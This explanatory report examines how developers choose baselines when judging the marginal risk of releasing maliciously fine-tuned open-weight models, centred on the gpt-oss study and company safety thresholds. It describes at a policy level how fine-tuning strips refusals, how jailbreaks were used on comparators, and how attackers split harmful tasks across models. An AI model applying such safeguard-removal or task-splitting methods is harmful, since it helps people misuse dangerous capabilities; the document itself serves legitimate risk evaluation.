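# Choosing Comparison Baselines for Fine-Tuned Open-Weight Models

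## Why a fine-tuned model's score needs a comparison

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service.

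Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it and small organisations adapt it cheaply, but it also permanently gives the model to anyone who wants to misuse it. Some developers therefore simulate an attacker before release by training the model further on dangerous tasks and measuring how well it then performs. The resulting score is of little use in deciding whether to release the model until testers compare it with a baseline, which may be another model, a tool such as a search engine, a group of people, or the state of the world in some past year. Whether the score looks reassuring or alarming can depend on which baseline they choose.

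### Why testers fine-tune a model before release

Developers guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by adding external measures, such as programs that screen prompts and answers or staff who close abusive accounts. The external measures disappear with an open release, because anyone who runs the weights on a private machine can leave out the screening programs.

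Trained refusals last a little longer. They are stored in the model's weights along with everything else it has learned, so anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that the most tamper-resistant methods had withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outsiders attacked them. It adds that even a model that withstood thousands of steps might fall to an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a British government study, says that the effort needed varies and is not always clear in advance.

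Most users will never try to remove a model's safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that many lack the skill or the incentive, and that the worry is about highly motivated attackers. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how one professional team can strip the safeguards and post the altered model for ordinary users to download. The original developer cannot recall it. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues recorded at more than three million downloads a month.

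A test of the model as released is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker will eventually have. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) criticised earlier open releases on this ground in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, because developers had mainly reported how often their models refused unsafe prompts. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one of the team's own biology tests only because it refused to answer, so the score reflected its unwillingness, which an attacker can change. The remedy, which they call malicious fine-tuning (MFT), is for testers to remove the refusals themselves, raise the model's dangerous capabilities as far as they can, and test the result.

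MFT is a form of elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability through training, tools, prompts or repeated attempts. Stronger elicitation produces a better estimate of the worst case, though it remains an estimate. If the elicitation is weak, an attacker may easily beat the score. Wallace and colleagues note that their own elicitation may have fallen short, for example because they used small training sets and fairly simple tools.

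Tse and colleagues now call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. Few developers have published results from such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported them before release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) has since described another case, a fine-tuning study of the company's Inkling models.

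### Absolute risk, marginal risk and uplift

Suppose a candidate model, the one being considered for release, answers 58% of the questions on a biology test after MFT. That score is hard to interpret on its own because the test may be easy or hard. The test is also probably a proxy benchmark, a set of harmless or partial tasks that stands in for the dangerous ability, because testers have good reasons not to let anyone attempt the dangerous task itself. A typical proxy task is finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol, and finding 58% of such mistakes doesn't mean the model has a 58% chance of helping someone carry out the dangerous task.

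What a developer would ideally like to know is the absolute risk, the total risk that exists once the model is available. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain why nobody can measure it well: catastrophes are rare, they depend heavily on context, and there is little evidence from which to estimate their probability. Comparisons are easier. Hence the interest in marginal risk:

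marginal risk = risk with the release − risk under the baseline

Both terms refer to the same kind of harm over the same period. For the first, analysts have to forecast a future in which the weights are public. Someone has to choose the second, even though it can look like a plain fact about the world.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made that choice part of their definition. They measured the added risk of open models against "pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points". They also allowed hypothetical baselines, such as a world in which the developer offers the same model only through a controlled service. Williams and colleagues list further candidates: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

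Two analysts can agree on everything about a new model and still report very different marginal risks if they use different baselines. If the risk, in arbitrary units, is 10 with the release, 9 in today's world with the open models already in circulation, and 4 in a world with only the tools of 2023, then the marginal risk is 1 against today's baseline and 6 against the 2023 baseline. The difference of 5 is the risk that other models have added since 2023 (9 − 4), and it doesn't depend on the new model's risk.

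The 2023 baseline in this example is a pre-AI baseline, meaning one without modern AI systems. The other is a post-AI baseline, which includes the most capable models already available. The terms come from *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, which reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they mean. People also disagree about whether the baseline should rise as open models improve.

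Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the baseline alone. The direct way to measure it is to give the same task to two groups, only one of which has the model. A benchmark usually measures the model working by itself instead. Marginal risk depends on uplift, but also on how many people would attempt the harm, what else stands in their way and how defenders respond.

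Kapoor and colleagues wanted analysts to assess, in order, the threat and the people behind it, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, the ease of building new defences, and the remaining uncertainty. They checked seven published analyses of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues observed that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

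### One score, four claims

In this hypothetical example, a developer fine-tunes its candidate model for a dangerous domain, and the model scores 58 out of 100 on a proxy benchmark. The developer has four other scores on the same test.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Candidate's difference | Claim that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing open-weight model | 55 | +3 | The release would raise the best score available from downloadable weights by 3 points. |
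| Closed frontier model | 66 | −8 | A model that does better on this test already exists, under its developer's control. |
| Novices with a search engine | 30 | +28 | The model by itself does much better on this test than untrained people do with ordinary tools. |
| Experts | 54 | +4 | The model does slightly better on this test than trained specialists. |

All four claims are true together, and each is narrower than it may sound.

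The first comes closest to what the release would change for an attacker who relies on open weights. It assumes that such an attacker could get no more than 55 from the older model. If the developer fine-tuned only its own model, some or all of the 3 points may come from the fine-tuning, and the older model might have gained as much. The lead may also be due to chance, because on a test of 200 questions each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is more than the difference. Even equal scores would not show that the release changes nothing for an attacker, because one model may be easier to use than the other. For Inkling, Thinking Machines judged it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not push dangerous capabilities forward. It also considered whether the model's accessibility or ease of customisation could make harmful capability easier to obtain.

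The 8-point deficit against the closed model is reassuring only to the extent that attackers can get that model's full performance of 66. Its developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. If these safeguards limited an attacker to a score of 40, the attacker would do better with the existing open model, which scores 55, and the relevant difference would again be the 3 points in the first claim.

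The 28-point lead over novices is the difference between the model working alone and people working without it. It is the easiest gap to misread, because it looks like uplift. Measuring uplift requires a score for novices who use the model, which the developer doesn't have. Those novices may ask poor questions or fail to notice a wrong answer. If they scored 41, their uplift over a search engine would be 11 points. The existing open model already scored 25 points above the novices, so most of the 28-point lead also predates the candidate.

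The comparison with experts measures the model's level of ability, regardless of what other AI models can do. It is therefore relevant to a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or no release. It doesn't show what releasing the model would change, or that the model could replace an expert, because a written test leaves out much of what experts do.

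An advocate of release could accurately quote the second row of the table, and an opponent could accurately quote the third. One defence is to choose the baseline before anyone has seen the scores. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project, similarly proposes that testers write down the assumed attacker's skills, money and time beforehand, much as medical researchers file an analysis plan before a trial.

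### The set-up of the gpt-oss study

OpenAI faced these choices in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues applied MFT to a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They wanted to know how its dangerous capabilities compared with existing baselines, and how much those capabilities could increase further with stronger elicitation. Their results were one input to the release decision, which under OpenAI's policy also depended on threat models and available safeguards.

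That policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three areas of severe risk: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because they thought the model was far from the threshold and unlikely to reach it with a little more training. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They also made a version with only the refusals removed, to separate the effect of compliance from that of added skill.

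The assumed attacker understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure US dollar sum on computing, but cannot build a model of gpt-oss's quality from scratch. An attacker who could do that would hardly need the weights, so the release would matter much less.

The open-weight baselines were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. Wallace and colleagues tested them without any MFT, and acknowledge that this understates how capable an attacker could make them. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to get some idea of what web access might add.

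Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as the closed-weight comparator. For biology, they used a helpful-only version, which does not refuse requests, to represent an attacker who gets around o3's safeguards. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" towards creating known threats. "Counterfactual" implies another baseline, which the definition, as Wallace and colleagues quote it, does not specify.

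The study also included human expert scores where they were available, which was for some of the biology tests and none of the cybersecurity ones. It had no group of novices with a search engine, so it has no equivalent of the third row of the invented table. Most of its tests were harmless proxies.

The choice of comparators dates from mid-2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has since reported that a later Kimi model, K3, outperforms GLM-5.2, which was the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities as of June 2026. A developer repeating the study today would have to replace every open model in it.

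## Deciding which comparison the release decision calls for

The gpt-oss study compared one model with open-weight models, a closed model and, where scores existed, human experts. Those comparisons bear on different decisions, so a developer repeating the study should identify the decision it has to make before choosing comparators.

### Three questions about a release

A developer may want to know whether a model crosses a capability threshold that the developer set in advance in its safety policy. In the simplest case, other companies' models don't affect the result. For example, if the threshold is a certain amount of help to a novice, a model that gives that much help crosses it even if ten other models already have.

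The developer may instead want to know whether the release would add to what attackers already have. It then has to compare the model with whatever an attacker can get today: search engines, published research, existing open-weight models, and closed models to the extent that their safeguards fail. The answer can change within weeks if someone else releases a better model, even if the candidate stays the same.

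The developer may also ask whether the model moves the frontier, meaning that it would be the most capable model in the dangerous area. For this question, the baseline is the best existing model, open or closed. Nobody has yet seen the abilities of such a model in use, so the developer has less experience to draw on when judging how people will use them.

The answers can differ for the same model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reported that the company's closed model Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two cybersecurity thresholds, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. An open-weight model could now reach the lower threshold, "High", and still be well behind the frontier. But if no other open-weight model had reached High, releasing it would add a great deal to what attackers can download. Conversely, in an area where all models are weak, a new model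 could be the best and still be far below any threshold.

Kapoor and colleagues traced part of the dispute over open models to this kind of mismatch. Analysts had studied different parts of the problem under different assumptions, then disagreed about the conclusions.

### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

Their framework is for finding out what open models add to a particular kind of misuse. It adapts threat modelling from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system and how. The steps are:

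1. **Identify the threat.** Analysts name the misuse, describe how someone would carry it out, and say who that person is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and resources.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** They ask how much of this harm people already do, or could do, without open models.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as criminal penalties.
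4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** An open model may only duplicate an existing risk, for example by repeating biology that is on Wikipedia. It may create a risk that existing defences already handle, or one that overwhelms them.
5. **Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can build new tools, sometimes with the same open models.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Forecasts of how fast models will improve or get cheaper belong here.

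A difference between two benchmark scores is evidence for the fourth step only, so a developer that publishes nothing else has left out most of the analysis. This omission was common in the earlier studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, although they noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. Such a study can't establish by itself that open models have increased the risk.

One of the framework's two main baselines is existing technology, such as web search. Comparing the model with this baseline shows whether it gives people anything they could not already find. For instance, open language models can produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of it is also on the internet.

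The other baseline is closed models, which shows how much risk openness itself adds. Analysts using it must examine how well the closed model's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer, since users can get around a service's safeguards too. If those safeguards are weak, opening the weights adds less risk than it appears to, because attackers could already misuse the closed version.

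Kapoor and colleagues assessed marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made this possible for years, but fine-tuned open image models let non-experts make such images of specific people on an ordinary laptop or even a phone.

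Those judgements date from February 2024, and the first needs redoing. It depended on the assumption, stated under the sixth step, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 2024 result as if it described current models, although Astra is closed and so doesn't show that open-weight models now pose a high marginal risk.

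Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to release a model. The framework has no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits of release, or for assessing the downsides of withholding a model. It also can't cover risks nobody has thought of yet.

US policy soon took a similar approach. An October 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to report to the president on open models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published that report in July 2024. The report also considered marginal risk, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The NTIA report is now mainly of historical interest, as an early case of a government adopting a marginal baseline. It predates DeepSeek R1 and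 gpt-oss, so its finding about the evidence is of little use in judging models that capable.

### How companies word their thresholds

Checking whether a model has reached a capability threshold can still require a baseline, because companies often define thresholds by how much the model helps someone, which can only be measured by comparison. By December 2025, nine of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, contained capability thresholds, but their baselines differ.

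**OpenAI** sets its baseline at a fixed date. The definition of High quoted in the gpt-oss study doesn't state a baseline, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards creating known threats, relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Because this baseline predates ChatGPT, no competitor's release can raise it.

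The company's other thresholds set their baselines differently. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and the definition gives no date for "existing". The AI self-improvement threshold uses what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024 as its baseline.

The biology definition was still current in 2026. OpenAI repeated it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework would change, but the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still assesses models against High and Critical.

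Meta adopted a much more demanding test in its 2025 framework, which set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reached the critical level only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model", as quoted by Williams and colleagues, who found it unclear how Meta applies this test. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, describes the existing tools in Meta's comparison as including other frontier models. On that reading, even a closed model could count as something attackers already have.

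The phrase "uniquely enable" comes from Meta's 2025 document, which has since been replaced. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April and described it as significantly updated and more rigorous. The framework still starts from catastrophic outcomes, and it covers loss of control as well as cyber, chemical and biological risks.

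**Microsoft's** 2025 framework considers a model's "marginal capability uplift" over currently available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". This comparison is part of a wider assessment that also covers safeguards and social factors. The framework's risk levels have no such baseline. METR quotes the high level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as including "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person developing a known threat, with no baseline given. The new edition, *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), still tracks whether a model gives "significant capability uplift" to someone seeking such weapons.

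Amazon's 2025 thresholds for these weapons and for cyberattacks depend on whether a model gives people material help beyond published research or "existing tools, such as internet search". Internet search is only an example, and an open-weight model is arguably an existing tool too. Williams and colleagues note that the phrase might include other models.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework measures added harm against a baseline without generative AI, while Anthropic's policy, as the Frontier Model Forum described it in June 2025, used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess risk before safeguards. Some policies also let a company relax its safeguards after a competitor's release, but these clauses don't change whether a model has crossed the threshold.

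### One result under four wordings

The wording can decide the verdict. Suppose the developer in the earlier hypothetical example runs a study with people, and four groups of novices attempt the same proxy tasks:

- with only the tools of 2021, they score 28;
- with today's internet search and no AI, they score 30;
- with search and the best existing open-weight model, they score 39;
- with search and the candidate, they score 41.

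We assume the developer has fine-tuned both models equally well and the differences aren't due to chance. The companies don't specify in their definitions how many points would be "meaningful" or "material", so we also assume 10 points is enough.

| Wording | What the candidate is compared with | Gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" in biology | Tools of 2021 | +13 | Crosses the threshold |
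| Amazon, if "existing tools" excludes AI models | Internet search | +11 | Crosses the threshold |
| Amazon, if "existing tools" includes open-weight models | Existing open-weight model | +2 | Does not cross it |
| Microsoft (2025), marginal uplift | Existing open-weight model | +2 | Counts towards a lower rating, but other factors also matter |
| Meta (2025), "uniquely enable" | A world without this particular model | Not decisive | Depends on what the scenario requires |

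The candidate is the same in every row. Its users do 13 points better than people with the tools of 2021, but the older open-weight model already provided 11 of those points. The improvement is therefore 13 points under OpenAI's wording and 2 points under Microsoft's comparison.

Meta's 2025 test instead depends on whether novices could carry out the catastrophic scenario only with the candidate, not on the size of its lead. If they needed a score of 35, they could already do it with the existing open-weight model, so the candidate would not be critical. If they needed 40, only the candidate would get them there, and a lead of 2 points would make it critical. If they needed 50, neither model would be enough. To apply the test, a developer therefore needs an estimate of how much ability the scenario takes, which proxy benchmarks rarely provide. If closed models also counted and novices scored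 45 with one, the candidate would no longer be essential when the scenario required 40.

These differences matter more for open weights than for a closed service. OpenAI requires strong safeguards against misuse before it deploys a closed model rated High, and it can build them into its service. Most of those safeguards would not work once the weights are public, so rating an open-weight model High comes close to deciding against releasing it.

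A fixed baseline suits a company that wants to know how much help its model would give, regardless of what others have done. A current baseline is better for estimating what withholding the weights would achieve. In the example, withholding them would deny attackers 2 points, and an honest account of the decision would report both this figure and the 13 points measured against the fixed baseline. There is a separate dispute about how far the baseline should rise as other models improve.

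### Setting the amount of testing by distance from the frontier

Tse and colleagues put the frontier question to practical use in their November 2026 framework. Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, published it together. Z.AI develops the open-weight GLM models, so it was helping to write rules for releases like its own.

Under the framework, scrutiny depends on how the candidate compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that matches them should go through standardised tests and follow shared safety guidance. For a release well below them, simplified tests and self-governance by the community and industry are enough.

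This is a sensible way to spend a limited testing budget, since people know least about models at the frontier. But the developer has to do a fair amount of testing to find out how far its model is from the frontier, and the framework doesn't specify how large a gap counts as "well below". The frontier also moves, so an open-weight model that matches the closed frontier this year may be well below it next year and qualify for lighter testing, even though its abilities haven't changed.

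Distance from the frontier doesn't decide whether the developer may release the model. For that, Tse and colleagues use thresholds, and they argue that the thresholds should be lower for open weights than for closed models. They give several reasons:

- **The setting.** A closed service's safeguards absorb some of the risk, and an open release loses most of them.
- **The users.** An open release reaches everyone from ordinary users to well-funded teams, and the developer can't admit some and exclude others.
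- **The ability that counts.** Testers can assess a closed model with its refusals and monitoring in place, but they have to assess an open-weight model by its worst case.

Suppose a developer accepts closed models that score up to 70 on the earlier biology test but sets the limit for open-weight models at 50. The candidate scored 58 after MFT, so the developer could offer it through a service but should not publish the weights, even though the closed frontier model scored 8 points higher, at 66.

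Tse and colleagues also consider how well society could withstand the harm, for example through DNA-synthesis companies that screen their orders. Open models can strengthen that resilience by giving defenders tools they can adapt and run themselves. Even a "fixed" threshold of this kind therefore depends partly on the world's defences, though not on competitors' scores, and the same model could be above it in one year and below it in another.

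The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have maliciously fine-tuned, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, which Z.AI first gave to selected security partners to test, then offered more widely through a service, and released as open weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

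The two parts of the framework can conflict. If closed models are far past a danger threshold, an open-weight model could be well below them and still be past it too. The distance rule would allow simplified testing for that model. The red zone should prevent its release, but only if the simplified tests can detect that it is past the threshold. A developer using this framework should at least run enough tests to rule out the red zone before relying on simplified testing.

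### What the EU Code of Practice allows

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, signatories must define their own measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond the model's current level. They may add other suitable metrics. The quoted passage doesn't prescribe a baseline for measuring capability. OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of how it meets the Code, and the framework's second biology tier uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

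The Code is less clear on whether a company may also argue from what other models can do. Williams and colleagues conclude that a comparison with open models appears permissible under Commitment 6, which covers security, including protecting the weights against theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing this one. Williams and colleagues found it less clear that such a comparison is allowed for safety measures under Commitment 5.

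The permission is of little use to a developer about to publish its weights, because anyone will be able to download the model without stealing it. Such a developer would want to know whether it can cite existing open-weight models to justify weaker measures against misuse, but the Code is unclear on this. It is safer to assess the model against the developer's own risk tiers and report any comparison with other models as additional evidence.

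### Matching the decision to a baseline

| Decision | Baseline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model cross a threshold in the developer's policy? | The policy's fixed standard, including any dated baseline such as the tools of 2021 | It does not show what the release would change, and terms such as "meaningful" leave room for judgement. |
| Would the release add to what attackers already have? | The best tools and open-weight models available now, plus closed models as far as attackers can get past their safeguards | The baseline rises with every release, so many small additions can become a large one. |
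| Would the model move the frontier? | The best existing model of any kind | Attackers may not be able to use the best closed model freely, so a weaker open-weight model can still add risk. |
| How much testing does the release need? | Distance from the best closed models | The developer has to test the model to learn the distance, and an unchanged model falls further behind as closed models improve. |
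| Should the developer publish the weights or offer the model only through a service? | The same model behind a controlled service | The baseline is hypothetical and depends on how well the service's safeguards would work. |

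## Comparing with the best existing open-weight models

To find out what a release would add for attackers, a developer can start with the models attackers can already download. An attacker with a choice of models will use the best one, so a new model helps only to the extent that it outperforms the existing ones. If the best existing model scores *b* on a task and the candidate scores *a*, the attacker's gain is *a* − *b* if the candidate is better and zero if it isn't.

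Existing open-weight models make a more reliable baseline than closed ones. A closed service can tighten its safeguards later, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Williams and colleagues warn that a company judging a competitor often has to rely on public claims that may be incomplete or exaggerated. This is much less of a problem when the competitor's weights are public, because the developer can test the model itself.

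### When attackers would not simply use the older model

The argument assumes that the two models are substitutes. Williams and colleagues examined this assumption in a related case, where a company weakens its safeguards because a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. They reasoned that the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. The same conditions apply when a developer publishes weights.

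They rated awareness as questionable. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and attackers may choose a famous model over a more capable one they have never heard of. A release by a well-known company could therefore reach people who would not have tried the older model.

Even a small group of such people can matter when the candidate's lead is small. In the earlier hypothetical study, novices scored 30 with internet search, 39 with search and the existing open-weight model, and 41 with search and the candidate. If all attackers already use the existing model, the release raises their scores by 2 points. If a quarter of them would have used only search but will take up the new model, that quarter gains 11 points and the average gain is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 11 = 4.25 points, more than twice as much. Even a candidate that was only as good as the older model would then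 raise the average by 2.25 points.

Developers have little evidence about the size of this group, but download counts show that the most popular model is not always the most capable. The Hugging Face page for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 records about 410,000 downloads in a month, while the older and weaker gpt-oss-120b had more than three million.

Williams and colleagues judged that switching costs are probably low in most cases, but they rated this condition as questionable because some models are harder to run or to connect to other software. They thought the costs of moving from a closed model to an open one could be especially high. Someone who already runs one open-weight model can try another by downloading it, if their hardware is powerful enough. gpt-oss-120b has an advantage here because it has only about 120 billion parameters, compared with about 671 billion for DeepSeek R1. GLM-5.3 has 753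 billion, and Cornelißen (2026) called its hardware requirements brutal in a German news article, *GLM-5.3*.

A small model that only equals a very large one on a benchmark may still add risk, because more people can run it privately. An attacker can run the large model on rented computers or through a hosting company, but a hosting company can keep records and close accounts. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they considered only scores in their gpt-oss study, although models could also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune.

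Williams and colleagues thought the condition least likely to hold was that attackers gain nothing from combining models. They cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), which describes how an attacker can split up a harmful task. The attacker sends the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model that would refuse the whole task, and the rest to a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

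An existing open-weight model can already serve as the weaker model, so a new one adds to this threat only if it works better in that role. Two open-weight models without refusals can still be more useful together than alone if their skills differ. Suppose a task has two steps. The older model succeeds at the first step 60% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, and the new model's rates are reversed. If the steps are independent, either model alone completes the task 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2). An attacker who uses each model for its better step succeeds 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Both models average 40% across the two steps, so a developer who compared only their averages would conclude that the new model added nothing.

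### Choosing the comparators

The developer has to decide whether "the best existing model" means a single model or the best model on each test. Suppose existing model A scores 60 on one test and 40 on another, model B scores 40 and 60, and the candidate scores 55 on both. The candidate is 5 points behind the best existing score on each test, but its average is 5 points higher than that of A or B.

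Comparing test by test suits an attacker who can run several models and pick one for each job, which is realistic for a well-funded group. Comparing averages suits an attacker who has the time or hardware for only one model. It also partly reflects the benefit of having both skills in a single model, which can matter in a long task that keeps switching between them. A developer should report both comparisons, because the test-by-test one is more favourable to release.

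Picking the highest of several scores also biases the comparison. On the 200-question test in the earlier example, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If three existing models are equally able and their errors are independent, the highest of their scores will be about 3 points too high on average. A candidate with a real lead of 3 points would then look no better than the existing models. Retesting the top-scoring existing model on new questions removes most of this bias.

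Modified versions that people can already download belong in the baseline too. Wallace and colleagues mention several "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, including the search company Perplexity's version of DeepSeek R1. These versions matter most where the original refuses many of the questions. The gpt-oss testers did not fine-tune the comparison models. On one biology test, they handled refusals by using jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) and by repeatedly sampling answers.

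Other modifications make a model weaker. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely so that the model fits into less memory, which usually makes it somewhat less capable. Hugging Face lists 37 quantized versions of GLM-5.3. Cornelißen put the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, which is little more than two bits per parameter and so probably refers to a heavily quantized copy. A tester who runs the full model may therefore be measuring a more capable model than an attacker with a single machine would have.

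The list of comparators also needs a cut-off date. In the gpt-oss study, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so DeepSeek R1 was the only open-weight comparator on its tests. Leaving out a model can only lower the best existing score, so any resulting error makes the candidate's lead look too large and the release look riskier than it is.

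Including a model too early has the opposite effect. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. A developer releasing its own weights between those dates could not fairly have counted Kimi K3 as an existing open-weight model. If planned releases counted, two developers planning releases in the same month could each cite the other's model as a reason to go ahead. A sensible procedure is to set the list of comparison models when testing begins, check on the day of release which models people can download, and report the results for both dates.

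Outside rankings can help, but they go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 as the leader in cybersecurity. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 came out in August and now leads the cyber index of the research group Epoch AI.

Developers should also be careful with public benchmarks, because a model may have been trained on the questions or very similar ones. An inflated score for the comparator makes the candidate appear to add less than it does. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI had written to avoid this problem.

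### How gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models

For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with open-weight models on four tests of their own and four from SecureBio.

| Test | What it measures | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that people rarely write down | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
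| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Within the margin of error of all three open-weight models |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Significantly better than the open-weight models |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Knowledge of pathogens, molecular biology, virology and advanced biology | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

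TroubleshootingBench provides the clearest evidence that gpt-oss was an advance. Biologists with PhDs wrote the questions from procedures that they had used in their own laboratories and that could not be found online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Even the original gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models on this test, so its lead did not depend on the malicious fine-tuning. But the test is small, with one question on each of 52 protocols.

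DeepSeek R1 also had web browsing on the SecureBio tests. This matters because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their fine-tuned model's improvement in biology to browsing and the removal of refusals, and attackers could take both steps with R1 too. Because both models had a browser, the lead of 3 to 5 points is a better guide to what gpt-oss added than a comparison with R1 without a browser would be.

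The study also compared the released version of gpt-oss, without browsing, with the other open-weight models. The testers considered this the most similar set-up. On most tests, at least one existing model scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier, and that its marginal risk was small. They called their results noisy because some margins of error were several points wide. They also warned that developers should consider absolute risk, because a series of small increases could add up.

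The study's evidence on open-weight models covers only biology. In cybersecurity, o3 was the only baseline, so the study can't show how much gpt-oss added to the hacking ability that people could already download. The argument that the cyber risk is small depends instead on the model's poor performance. None of the models could carry out an attack from start to finish in simulated networks without hints.

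Some outside critics who disagreed with the conclusion suspected that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss to do well on familiar benchmarks. They pointed to private or unusual tests on which it ranked below the largest Qwen models. If they are right, even the small lead in biology may be exaggerated. TroubleshootingBench is some evidence against their suspicion because its protocols were unpublished, though it was OpenAI's own test.

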